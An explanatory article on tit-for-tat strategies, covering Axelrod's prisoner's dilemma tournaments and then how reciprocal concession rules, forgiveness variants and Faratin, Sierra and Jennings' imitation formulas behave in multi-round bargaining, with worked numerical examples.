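# Tit-for-tat in bargaining: how reciprocal strategies work over many rounds, and what they reveal as test opponents

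## Background: tit-for-tat and bargaining over many rounds

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for two parties who deal with each other repeatedly. A player who follows it cooperates first, then answers each of the other side's moves in kind. The strategy became famous through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two moves. Computer scientists later adapted it to bargaining, where the parties may exchange dozens of offers before they agree or give up, and where it is much less obvious what answering "in kind" means.

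### The prisoner's dilemma

The game takes its name from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. In the version that most of the literature uses, the choices earn these points, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
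| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, because a player can punish a defection in one round by defecting in the next. It does so only if the players do not know which round will be the last. If they know, both defect in that round because no later round remains for punishment. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore make the game's end uncertain or apply a discount factor, d, which is the weight of the next round's points relative to this round's. A constant chance of continuing has the same mathematical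 effect as discounting.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) worked out how the best response to tit-for-tat depends on d, the weight of the next round relative to the current one. When d is 0.9, always cooperating is worth 30 points, always defecting 14, and alternating between the two 26.3. When d is 0.3, always cooperating is worth 4.3 points and always defecting 5.4. With these payoffs, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than always cooperating if d is at least two-thirds.

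### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the repeated game well, so he asked game theorists to submit programs, and fourteen did. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, while two that never cooperated would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, was submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto and won with an average of 504 points. Axelrod then circulated his analysis and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won.

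Axelrod's explanation starts with the fact that tit-for-tat never defects first. Neither did any of the other top eight programs in the first tournament, apart from some last-minute defections that he disregarded. These eight averaged between 472 and 504 points a game, while the best of the others averaged 401. Programs that never defect first do well largely because they score about 600 points a game with each other.

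That alone would leave a program open to exploitation, but tit-for-tat also retaliates at once. The second tournament showed why this matters. An entry called TESTER defected in the opening round to test the other program's response. If the other program retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other round. A more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, never punished TESTER. It would have won the first tournament but finished twenty-fourth in the second.

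After retaliating once, tit-for-tat forgives by cooperating again as soon as the other player does. An entry called FRIEDMAN, which never defected first but never cooperated again after a single defection, came near the bottom of the leading eight. But tit-for-tat's forgiveness did not always end the retaliation. The entry JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that it defected a tenth of the time after the other side had cooperated. When it met tit-for-tat, one stray defection in the sixth round led the two programs to take turns retaliating. A second stray defection in round 25 locked both into defecting for the rest of the game. They finished on 236 and 241, far below the 600 each would have scored by cooperating throughout.

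*A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) lists the same three properties as the main reasons tit-for-tat is considered so robust in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod added a fourth property, clarity, which means that other players can easily work out what tit-for-tat is doing and adjust to it.

Later work raises doubts about how much the two victories prove. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol, with Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the scores from the first tournament. It split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the program that had originally finished second won 30%. Part of the reason is that tit-for-tat owed its original lead to a low-ranking entry called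 DOWNING, against which it averaged 597 points while six of the other seven leading programs scored between 158 and 309. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports that tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of 50 in a later tournament close to Axelrod's in design. These results suggest that tit-for-tat does respectably in many settings and that no strategy is best in all of them.

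### Two limits from theory

Tit-for-tat can never finish a game ahead of its partner. When the partner starts a run of defections, it wins the first round of that run 5 to 0. Tit-for-tat wins 5 to 0 when the partner next cooperates, which evens the score. If the game ends before that happens, tit-for-tat loses by 5 points, as it did against JOSS. Otherwise, it ties. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments because he ranked programs by total points. Rapoport and colleagues point out that it comes last when programs are ranked by games won, because it wins none.

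Tit-for-tat's other limit concerns its threat to retaliate. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and two tit-for-tat players form one whenever d is at least two-thirds. But tit-for-tat generally fails a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires the pair to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce.

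If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, and the two then take turns defecting. From the retaliation on, the victim collects 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − d²). Overlooking the mistake would bring 3 points every round, worth 3/(1 − d). Retaliating is at least as good only if d is at most two-thirds. Cooperation already requires d to be at least two-thirds, so both conditions hold only when d is exactly two-thirds.

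A player who has just defected expects the partner to defect next. The player can keep defecting, for 1 point a round, or cooperate now and collect 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. Tit-for-tat prescribes defection if the partner also defected in the last round and cooperation if the partner did not, and both instructions are best only if d is exactly one-quarter. The previous case required d to be two-thirds, so no discount factor satisfies both conditions.

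With other payoffs, the two conditions can coincide. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988) derived the general requirement in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*. They called the resulting equilibrium "in a sense, accidental", because the slightest change in either player's discount factor destroys it. A patient victim would therefore rather not carry out the threat that sustains cooperation.

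### Bargaining: offers, values and deadlines

The standard protocol for two-party bargaining is alternating offers, in which each party, on its turn, can accept the standing offer, make a counteroffer or leave. One exchange of offers is a round, and a negotiation consists of all the rounds up to a deal or a breakdown.

Each party judges offers by their utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much it values a deal. When a deal covers several issues, a common method is to score each issue separately and take a weighted sum. Imagine a buyer and a supplier who must settle a price and a delivery time. The buyer wants a low price and fast delivery, the supplier the reverse. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on delivery and 0.3 on price, and the supplier puts 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery. Each possible deal then gives these utilities, the buyer's first:

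| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **€1,000** | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| **€1,500** | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.65 |
| **€2,000** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.00, 1.00 |

Meeting in the middle on both issues gives each side 0.50. A high price with fast delivery gives each side 0.70, because each party gets its way on the issue it cares about more. The middle deal is therefore wasteful. A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Five deals meet this condition: the three with delivery in one week and the other two at €2,000.

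A party's reservation value is the worst deal it will still accept, which usually depends on what it can get elsewhere. John Nash proposed the Nash point in 1950. It is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal, and it is distinct from the Nash equilibrium. If failing to agree is worth 0 to both parties, the Nash point is €2,000 with delivery in one week, where the product is 0.49. If the buyer has an offer worth 0.60 from another supplier, the buyer's gain from the €2,000 deal shrinks to 0.10, and the Nash point moves to €1,500 with delivery in one week. Researchers often use the Pareto frontier and the Nash point to compare negotiators. For example, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists closeness to the Pareto frontier as one measure of an outcome and the Nash point as a measure of its fairness.

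Something must also stop the parties from haggling forever. One way to do this is to set a deadline. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, both sides get 0 if they have not agreed by the deadline. The other way is to apply a discount factor, which in bargaining is the share of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay.

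The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that discounting alone can determine how two rational parties divide a fixed sum. The responder can refuse an offer and make the next one, so the proposer must offer just enough that the responder gains nothing by waiting. If the proposer's share is x, the responder must get d times x, where d is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when delayed by one round. The shares add up to 1, so the proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the responder gets d/(1 + d), the formula that *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives for equally patient players. With d at 0.9, the parties agree in the first round on a split of about 53 to 47. As d approaches 1, the split approaches half and half, which is the Nash bargaining solution to this problem. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) therefore treats Rubinstein's game as another way to reach essentially the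 same solution.

The calculation requires each player to know how patient the other is and what the other wants, which negotiators seldom know. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating programs, defends its use of private reservation values as a standard assumption in bargaining research. Without this information, a negotiator cannot compute the ideal offer and needs a workable rule for choosing the next one.

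### Opponents that follow the clock and opponents that react

*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) contains the most influential set of such rules. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings were designing software agents for a British Telecom process that priced networks for customers, in which the agents of different departments bargained over the cost, quality and timing of each other's services. In their model, an agent accepts an offer if it is worth more than the counteroffer the agent was about to make, so the way the agent chooses its counteroffers also determines which offers it accepts.

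A time-based opponent lets the clock decide. Its offers follow a schedule, whatever the other side does. At time t, with a deadline at T, it has moved this fraction of the way from its best value to its reservation value:

α(t) = k + (1 − k) · (t/T)^(1/β)

The constant k fixes the opening offer, and β sets how the fraction rises from there to 1 at the deadline. Take a buyer with k = 0 who hopes to pay €1,000 and will go no higher than €2,000. With β = 1 the schedule is linear, and the buyer offers €1,500 halfway to the deadline. With β below 1 the schedule is called Boulware, and the buyer makes most of the concessions late. At β = 0.2 the halfway offer is only €1,031, and most of the increase comes in the last fifth of the time. With β above 1 the buyer is called a conceder and makes most of the concessions early. At β = 5 the halfway offer is €1,871. A concession here means an offer that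 gives its maker less than their previous offer did.

A behaviour-based opponent computes its offers from the other side's earlier offers. Tit-for-tat is the standard example, and Faratin and colleagues gave three formulas for it. They recommended imitation as protection against exploitation when an agent is under no great pressure to agree. Unlike an agent that follows a schedule, an imitating agent has nothing to copy until it has seen the other side move, so its first offers must come from somewhere else.

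### Two senses of "repeated"

A negotiation with many rounds resembles a repeated game, but players in Axelrod's repeated prisoner's dilemma score points in every round, while negotiators score nothing until one of them accepts an offer and ends the negotiation. A negotiator who answers stubbornness with stubbornness therefore loses no points immediately. The loss comes later, when the delay makes the deal worth less or the negotiation ends without one.

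The closer parallel to Axelrod's game is a series of negotiations between the same parties, such as a firm and a supplier who renew their contract every year. Each contract has its own payoff, and either party can reward or punish the other for its behavior the year before.

Most of the literature on tit-for-tat in bargaining concerns rounds within a single negotiation. Baarslag and colleagues built a program that responds to the other side's offers round by round while moving towards its estimate of the Nash point. Faratin and colleagues confined their model to single encounters, even though some departments in their British Telecom example bargained with each other repeatedly over the same service.

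## What counts as returning a concession

In the prisoner's dilemma, every move is either cooperation or defection, but whether a bargaining offer such as €1,500 with delivery in two weeks is cooperative depends on what the same party offered before, what each party values and who is judging. To play tit-for-tat with offers, a party must therefore decide what counts as cooperating, how to measure it, what to offer first and when to accept.

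### Opening and accepting

A concession is the natural candidate for a cooperative move, and making one takes two offers. In *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, Endriss describes the most natural picture of negotiation as one in which each party starts with a proposal that particularly benefits itself and then revises it bit by bit. By that custom, opening with a demand for everything is not a defection, and the first chance to cooperate comes with the second offer. "Cooperate first" therefore has no obvious translation. A negotiator could make the first concession without waiting for one, or could open with an offer less favorable to itself than its best one.

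Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, had to choose an opening move for tit-for-tat in a game where each player gives away between 0 and 10 coins. They chose six, which they acknowledged was somewhat arbitrary. Ten would have been the most cooperative opening, but people seldom begin that way. In an earlier experiment with a maximum of four coins, only 6% of participants gave all four at the start, while 71% gave one or two.

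Accepting an offer has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma. Baarslag and colleagues gave their program, Nice Tit for Tat, an acceptance rule much like the one Faratin and colleagues had used, which compares the standing offer with the program's own next offer. They also had the program wait, if time is short and a gap remains, for an offer it does not expect the other side to improve on. Under the basic rule, a negotiator who answers a perceived slight by planning a tougher offer also becomes harder to satisfy.

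### Four ways to reciprocate

The buyer in the earlier example puts a weight of 0.7 on delivery and 0.3 on price, and the supplier has the opposite weights. The buyer has asked for delivery in one week at €1,000, and the supplier has asked for three weeks and €2,000. The supplier now offers two weeks, still at €2,000. This lowers the supplier's utility by 0.15 and raises the buyer's by 0.35, so the size of the concession depends on whose utility is used to measure it.

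Baarslag and colleagues point out that a negotiator can measure the other side's step by what the other side gave up or by what the negotiator gained. The same choice arises for the reply, which makes four ways to reciprocate. In the example they work out as follows:

| Buyer measures the supplier's step by | Buyer matches that amount in | Buyer's next offer | Buyer's utility | Supplier's utility |
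|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain (0.35) | Buyer's loss | €1,000, 2 weeks | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Buyer's gain (0.35) | Supplier's gain | €1,500, 1 week | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Supplier's loss (0.15) | Buyer's loss | €1,500, 1 week | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Supplier's loss (0.15) | Supplier's gain | €1,000, 2 weeks | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Each reply returns the concession exactly by its own measure, but one of the two resulting offers costs the buyer more than twice as much as the other.

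Baarslag and colleagues chose the method in the first row, which measures both sides' concessions by the agent's own utility. When the other party's offer improves for the agent, the agent replies with an offer that is worse for itself. They chose this method because an agent knows its own utility. The other three methods need an opponent model, an estimate of what the other party wants, which they call "inherently unreliable".

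The first row also shows the drawback, since the buyer gives up 0.35 and the supplier receives only 0.15. If the parties can agree on any number of days, and utility changes evenly between the listed values, €2,000 with delivery in eight days reduces the buyer's utility by the same 0.35 and is worth 0.72 to the supplier. To find offers like this, the buyer needs some idea of the supplier's preferences. Nice Tit for Tat therefore keeps an opponent model, but doesn't use it to measure the other side's concessions, so a wrong model can make a reply less attractive to the other side without distorting the agent's measure of what it has received. An agent that only matched one utility loss with another would also settle for deals worth half, so Baarslag and colleagues had the agent aim for its estimate of the Nash point.

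### Six kinds of step

Measuring by one's own utility rewards results and ignores intentions. To see how far the two can diverge, it helps to look at both parties' utilities at once. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov (2011), in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*, sort each step, meaning the change from a party's previous offer to its new one, into six classes:

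| Step | Utility to the party making it | Utility to the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | Rises | Rises |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls or stays the same |
| Concession | Falls | Rises or stays the same |
| Unfortunate | Falls or stays the same | Falls |
| Nice | Stays the same | Rises |
| Silent | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Hindriks and colleagues use "concession" more narrowly than usual, only for steps that do not hurt the other side. They include steps that leave the other side exactly where it was, because the side making the step can still argue that it gave something up. In practice they also allow some tolerance, so a step that lowers its maker's utility by only 0.005 can count as "nice".

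A negotiator that judges steps by its own utility uses only the last column. It cannot tell a fortunate step from a concession, so it will concede in return for a step in which the other side gave up nothing. It also mistakes an unfortunate step for a selfish one and will punish a party that has given something up.

Unfortunate steps are easy to make when the parties want the same thing without knowing it. Hindriks and colleagues take an example from Howard Raiffa's account of talks between New York City and a police officers' union. The two sides disagreed about almost everything, but both wanted to dismiss the police commissioner. If either side had "conceded" that point, both would have been worse off.

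Their experiments suggest how often this happens to software. One program conceded on every issue without estimating what the other side wanted. When it bargained over a used car, 21% of its steps in one role and 12% in the other were unfortunate. In negotiations over a service contract, where the two sides' preferences were the most strongly opposed of the three cases tested, the figure was 2% in both roles. Misunderstandings are more likely when the two sides' preferences partly agree, because when they want opposite things on every issue, whatever one gives up the other gains.

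How often a program takes unfortunate steps also depends on the other side's behavior. A second program, Trade-Off, tried to make its offers resemble the ones it received. In the New York case, 9% to 10% of its steps were unfortunate against a copy of itself, and 36% to 37% against a program making random offers. Hindriks and colleagues conclude that negotiators cannot avoid unfortunate steps without enough knowledge of the subject or of the other party.

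Even with only two issues, a sincere concession can make an offer worse for the other side. Suppose a supplier offers delivery in one week for €2,000, which is worth 0.70 to each side. The supplier assumes that the buyer, like itself, cares mostly about price, so it cuts the price by €500 and takes an extra week in partial exchange. By the supplier's weights, it has given up 0.35 on price and recovered 0.15 on delivery, a sincere concession of 0.20. By the buyer's weights, the lower price is worth 0.15 and the extra week costs 0.35, so the new offer is 0.20 worse.

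### How one misread step echoes

Now suppose both parties play tit-for-tat, each measuring offers by its own utility. When a party receives a worse offer, it changes the delivery date to raise its own demand by the amount it lost. Before the supplier's misjudged concession, the buyer's standing offer is €1,000 for delivery in 11 days.

| Turn | Offer | Buyer's utility | Supplier's utility | Change for the party receiving it |
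|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: buyer | €1,000, 11 days | 0.80 | 0.09 | |
| Before: supplier | €2,000, 7 days | 0.70 | 0.70 | |
| 1. Supplier | €1,500, 14 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 worse |
| 2. Buyer | €1,000, 7 days | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 worse |
| 3. Supplier | €1,500, 18 days | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.20 worse |
| 4. Buyer | €1,000, 7 days | 1.00 | 0.00 | None |
| 5. Supplier | €1,500, 18 days | 0.30 | 0.59 | None |

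On turn 2 the buyer takes back 0.20 by asking for delivery four days sooner. The supplier, which believes it has just made a concession, gets a worse offer in return and adds four days of its own. The buyer would retaliate again, but it is already asking for its best possible deal, so it repeats its offer. The supplier sees no change in the buyer's offer, so it keeps its own the same. From then on, each repeats its offer because the other does, even though the supplier's first offer was worth 0.70 to both.

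Hindriks and colleagues note that a selfish step can signal that the previous step was unwelcome. The buyer's demand on turn 2 is such a signal, but the supplier can recognize the signal only if it suspects that its own concession was unwelcome.

The prisoner's dilemma has a close parallel when the players take turns, as negotiators do. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares this version with the one in which both players move at once. When two tit-for-tat players alternate, each copies the other's last move, so after one mistaken defection every later move is a defection. Both then receive the punishment payoff of 1 until another error ends the run of defections. When they move at once, they take turns defecting after a mistake and still average 2.5 points each.

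Errors can start a run of retaliation, and they can also end one. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2020) reports that two tit-for-tat players do as badly as two players who choose at random over a long game with occasional misplayed moves. With Axelrod's payoffs, each averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

Whether players move simultaneously or alternate also determines which remedies for errors work. Pavlov cooperates only if both players made the same move last time. Neill shows that two Pavlov players recover from an error within two rounds when they move simultaneously, but fall into a six-turn cycle of defections and cooperation when they alternate. Another strategy, Firm But Fair, cooperates unless the other player has just exploited it. Two such players recover only when they alternate. A remedy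 that works in Axelrod's version of the game therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to bargaining.

### Forgiveness, and what it means for offers

Forgiveness still seems to help when players take turns. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated the payoffs for every pairing of the strategies they studied in a game with alternating moves and random errors. They found that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable even when some players exploit others. In bargaining, the difficulty is deciding what to forgive and how.

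*Generous tit-for-tat* returns every cooperative move but lets some defections pass. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version that retaliates against two-thirds of defections. When two such players meet, one accidental defection sets off two more on average before one of them lets a defection pass. With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who always defects against this strategy still does worse than one who cooperates, averaging 2.33 points a round instead of 3.

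A negotiator can vary how generous it is, unlike a player with only two moves. For example, it might answer each backward step with one two-thirds as large. If both parties do this and keep to the same issue, each step is a third smaller than the last, and the sixth reply is less than a tenth the size of the original step. The drawback is that a party who steps back on purpose never faces an equally large step in return.

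*Tit-for-two-tats*, the forgiving version that TESTER exploited in Axelrod's second tournament, retaliates only after two defections in a row. The equivalent for offers is to overlook a single backward step and respond if another follows. In the example, the buyer would repeat its request for delivery in 11 days, which would prevent retaliation but leave the negotiation stuck. A player who declines to retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma is cooperating, but a negotiator who does so is only standing still, and a supplier that mirrors the buyer will stand still too. One of them has to make a concession that the other has not earned. A party could also exploit the strategy by alternating large steps back with small steps forward, since it would never take two steps back in a row.

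*Contrite tit-for-tat* depends on a record of who is in the wrong. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may punish one in bad standing without losing its own. Boerlijst and colleagues trace what happens when one of two contrite players defects by mistake:

1. The player who made the mistake loses good standing.
2. In the next round that player cooperates while the other defects, which counts as justified punishment.
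3. Both are now in good standing, and both cooperate from the following round.

In a negotiation, a party that had sent a worse offer by accident would accept one tougher reply without retaliating. This contrition works if the party knows it made the mistake. Boerlijst and colleagues show that it breaks down when a player makes an error of perception. If one player wrongly believes that the other is in bad standing, the punishment looks unprovoked, and the two retaliate just as ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

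A misread concession is an error of this second kind. The supplier made exactly the offer it intended, so it has no reason to feel contrite. To see the mistake, it would have to work out from the buyer's reaction that the buyer cares more about delivery than about price. It could then make amends by returning to €2,000 and one week. Because the concession hurt both parties, reversing it would gain 0.20 for each. Hindriks and colleagues would call the concession an unfortunate step and its reversal a fortunate one.

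Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the generous and contrite approaches. Generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and contrition was even better against players who had. But the errors in the study were random slips in carrying out a choice, which contrition can repair. For negotiators with private preferences, generosity looks safer because it does not require the parties to agree on who started the quarrel.

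The experiment by Van Lange and colleagues is closer to bargaining in one respect, because the participants chose how much to cooperate. Each coin was worth half a guilder to its holder and a whole guilder to the other player. Participants played 53 rounds against a program that they took for another person. The program either returned the number of coins it had just received or returned one more, up to the maximum of ten. In some groups the computer removed two coins from a gift every sixth round, and only the giver knew when this had happened. The analysis covered 184 people, who meant to give the following average numbers of coins:

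| Program's strategy | No errors | Errors in both players' gifts | Errors in participant's gifts | Errors in program's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7.63 | 5.15 | 5.47 | 4.60 |
| Tit-for-tat plus one | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.57 | 6.30 |

Errors sharply reduced giving to the strict program but made no significant difference to giving to the generous one, whose one extra coin was enough to offset a loss of two every sixth round. Without errors, the gap between the two programs was not statistically significant.

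For offers, "plus one" would mean conceding slightly more than one has received. The result is encouraging, but the coins made the problem easier than it is in most negotiations. Everyone agreed that more coins were better for the recipient, so an error could make a gift look less generous than intended but could not make the giver's sacrifice harm the recipient. A negotiator who concedes a little more of something the other side doesn't want may only make matters worse.

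When cooperation comes in degrees, generosity can also increase it. Two strict tit-for-tat players who both open with six coins will give six forever, while two who add one coin each time will reach ten after four more rounds. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar effect in a mathematical model where players choose any level of cooperation from zero to one. A generous strategy earned the highest possible payoff against copies of itself, with or without errors, because it pushed contributions up to the most efficient level. Two negotiators who have fallen silent need the same kind of push. But uncooperative strategies could always invade the model's generous equilibrium, and a negotiator who regularly concedes more than it receives runs the same risk with a partner who simply keeps the difference.

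## Three formulas for imitating the other side's offers

When two parties bargain only over price, neither can concede by mistake, because both know that the buyer wants it lower and the seller wants it higher. They still have to decide how much to concede in return. If a buyer raises an offer from $100 to $110, a seller asking $290 could take off the same $10, or could match the proportion and take off about $26. Faratin and colleagues wrote formulas for both responses and added a third based on several past rounds.

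### The formulas

Number the offers in the order in which the parties make them. The imitator has just received offer n and is about to make offer n + 1. Its own previous offer was number n − 1, and the other side's were n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on. With x for the imitator's offers and y for the other side's, the rules are:

| Rule | The imitator's next offer, x(n + 1) |
|---|---|
| Relative tit-for-tat | x(n − 1) · y(n − 2δ) / y(n − 2δ + 2) |
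| Random absolute tit-for-tat | x(n − 1) + y(n − 2δ) − y(n − 2δ + 2) + (−1)^s · R(M) |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | x(n − 1) · y(n − 2γ) / y(n) |

The delay δ (delta) determines which of the other side's steps the imitator answers. With δ = 1, it answers the latest step, from y(n − 2) to y(n), and with δ = 2, it answers the step before that. The window γ (gamma) is the number of steps the averaged rule covers. With γ = 3, the imitator compares the other side's newest offer with the one three offers earlier. With γ = 1, the averaged rule is the same as the relative rule with a delay of 1.

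The imitator then keeps each result within its own range, from "lowest" to "highest", by computing min(max(result, lowest), highest). A seller with a range of $150 to $300 offers $150 if the formula gives $130, and $300 if it gives $350. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the relative formula, with the same limits, as the form of tit-for-tat used in negotiation.

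For an imitating seller, a ratio below 1 means that the buyer has raised its offer, so the seller lowers its price. A ratio above 1 means that the buyer has lowered its offer, so the seller raises its price. For an imitating buyer, a ratio above 1 means that the seller has lowered its price, so the buyer raises its offer, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. At exactly 1, the imitator repeats its last offer. In *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, an earlier account of the same model, Sierra, Faratin and Jennings liken this to a Boulware negotiator that ignores time.

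Only the absolute rule has a random term. R(M) is a random whole number between 0 and M, which the imitator adds if s is 0 and subtracts if s is 1. Sierra and colleagues included the term to help agents escape "local minima", which would include the stalemate in which two imitators each repeat an offer because the other does.

Whether a random step helps break a deadlock depends on its sign. In *Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations*, Lee and Chang (2008) choose the sign that benefits the imitator, so a seller adds to its price. Two deadlocked imitators would then drift apart. If the seller asks $3 more, the buyer offers $3 less, and the seller responds by raising its price another $3. A random step in the other side's favor starts them moving towards each other.

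An imitator can start using these rules after the other side has made δ + 1 offers, or γ + 1 for the averaged rule. Until then, in the version by Sierra and colleagues, it repeats its opening offer. A constant k sets where that offer falls in the imitator's range, with a buyer opening at lowest + k · (highest − lowest) and a seller at lowest + (1 − k) · (highest − lowest).

Two such imitators would never concede, since neither would have a concession to copy. In their 1998 experiments, Faratin and colleagues had the imitator follow its opening offer with a concession from a time-based schedule. That unprompted concession is the closest the model comes to cooperating first.

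### One negotiation, three results

Lee and Chang applied the relative and averaged rules to a seller facing a simple buyer. The seller opens at $300 and moves to $290, while the buyer opens at $100 and adds $10 every round. The seller goes first in each round, and the delay is 1. The last column below shows the absolute rule, without its random term, against the same buyer. Under the averaged rule, with its window of 3, the seller keeps cutting its price by $10 until round 4.

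| Round | Buyer's planned offer | Seller, relative | Seller, averaged | Seller, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 110 | 290 | 290 | 290 |
| 3 | 120 | 264 | 280 | 280 |
| 4 | 130 | 242 | 270 | 270 |
| 5 | 140 | 223 | 208 | 260 |
| 6 | 150 | 207 | 163 | 250 |
| 7 | 160 | 193 | 130 (deal) | 240 |
| 8 | 170 | 181 | | 230 |
| 9 | 180 | 171 (deal) | | 220 |
| 10 | 190 | | | 210 |
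| 11 | 200 | | | 200 (deal) |

The buyer accepts as soon as the seller asks no more than the buyer was about to offer. Lee and Chang compare the results with $200, the midpoint of the two opening offers. Following Howard Raiffa, they treat that midpoint as the reasonable price when neither side has exaggerated its opening. Only the absolute rule reaches $200; the seller gets $29 less under the relative rule and $70 less under the averaged rule.

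The $130 makes the averaged rule look somewhat worse than it is. By round 7 the buyer's standing offer is $150, and under the acceptance rule that Lee and Chang adopt, a seller about to ask for $130 would take the $150 instead. The lower limit they set for the seller in the relative example would also have stopped the fall at $150. The averaged rule still comes last, but by a smaller margin.

### Why the relative rule gives away too much

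In round 4 the seller's price is 290 × (100/110) × (110/120). The two 110s cancel, which leaves 290 × (100/120). Each later round adds one more fraction, and its top cancels the bottom of the fraction before it. If a stands for the seller's offers and b for the buyer's, with the round number after each, the price in round k is

a(k) = a(2) · b(1) / b(k − 1)

The buyer's offers between its first and its latest have cancelled out. Multiplying both sides by b(k − 1) shows that the seller's price times the buyer's latest offer always equals 290 × 100, or 29,000. The seller's price therefore falls as the buyer's offer rises, and the two meet at the square root of 29,000, about 170. So the relative rule leads the parties towards roughly the geometric mean of their opening offers, which is always below the midpoint when the two offers differ.

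For example, raising an offer from $100 to $110 costs the buyer $10, but the matching proportional cut from $290 costs the seller $26. In experiments by Faratin and colleagues, buyers unexpectedly did better than sellers. The researchers suspected that equal percentage changes lowered sellers' prices faster than they raised buyers' offers. The gap narrowed when time-based negotiators replaced the imitators.

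The cancellation has odd consequences for a strategy meant to respond to behavior. A buyer who jumps from $100 straight to $170 gets the $171 price in round 3 instead of round 9, so raising the offer slowly gains the buyer nothing. A buyer who lowers its offer for a few rounds and then restores it gets the same price as before. A longer delay changes little. If the seller waits one more round before imitating, cuts another $10 in the meantime and uses δ = 2, the price is 28,000/b(k − 2), with both the price and the buyer's offer in dollars. The deal then comes at $175, again in round 9.

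Sierra and colleagues used the cancellation to ask when a seller who lowers its price as time passes will reach a deal with a buyer who plays relative tit-for-tat. The buyer's offer always equals the product of the two opening offers divided by the seller's latest price. By the deadline the seller has lowered its price to its reservation value, so there is a deal if the product exceeds the square of that value, provided the buyer's own limit does not prevent it.

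Their paper has the inequality backwards, as an example shows. Suppose the seller opens at $200 and will go down to $150, and the buyer opens at $50. The product of the opening offers is 10,000, well below 150 squared, so the printed condition predicts a deal. But the buyer's offer has risen to only $67 by the time the seller reaches $150.

### The averaged rule does not average

Faratin and colleagues describe the third rule as taking the average of the percentage changes in the window. Their formula leaves out the division, so it applies the whole change over γ steps in every round. In round 5 of the example, the seller multiplies its price by 100/130, which answers all three of the buyer's steps so far. In round 6 it multiplies by 110/140, which covers one new step and two it has already answered. Each step by the buyer ends up counting three times.

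When the fractions cancel here, more is left over. By round 7 the price is

270 × (100 × 110 × 120) / (130 × 140 × 150)

From then on, the top of the fraction holds the buyer's three earliest offers and the bottom holds its three latest. The window therefore does not smooth out an erratic offer the way an average should. An unusually high bid by the buyer lowers the seller's price for one round under the relative rule, but for three rounds under the averaged rule, because the bid stays on the bottom of the fraction that long.

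A true average per step would take the cube root of each three-step change. The seller's prices in rounds 5 to 7 would then be $247, $228 and $212 instead of $208, $163 and $130. The seller would accept the buyer's $180 in round 10. This result is better than the relative rule's, partly because the seller starts imitating two rounds later.

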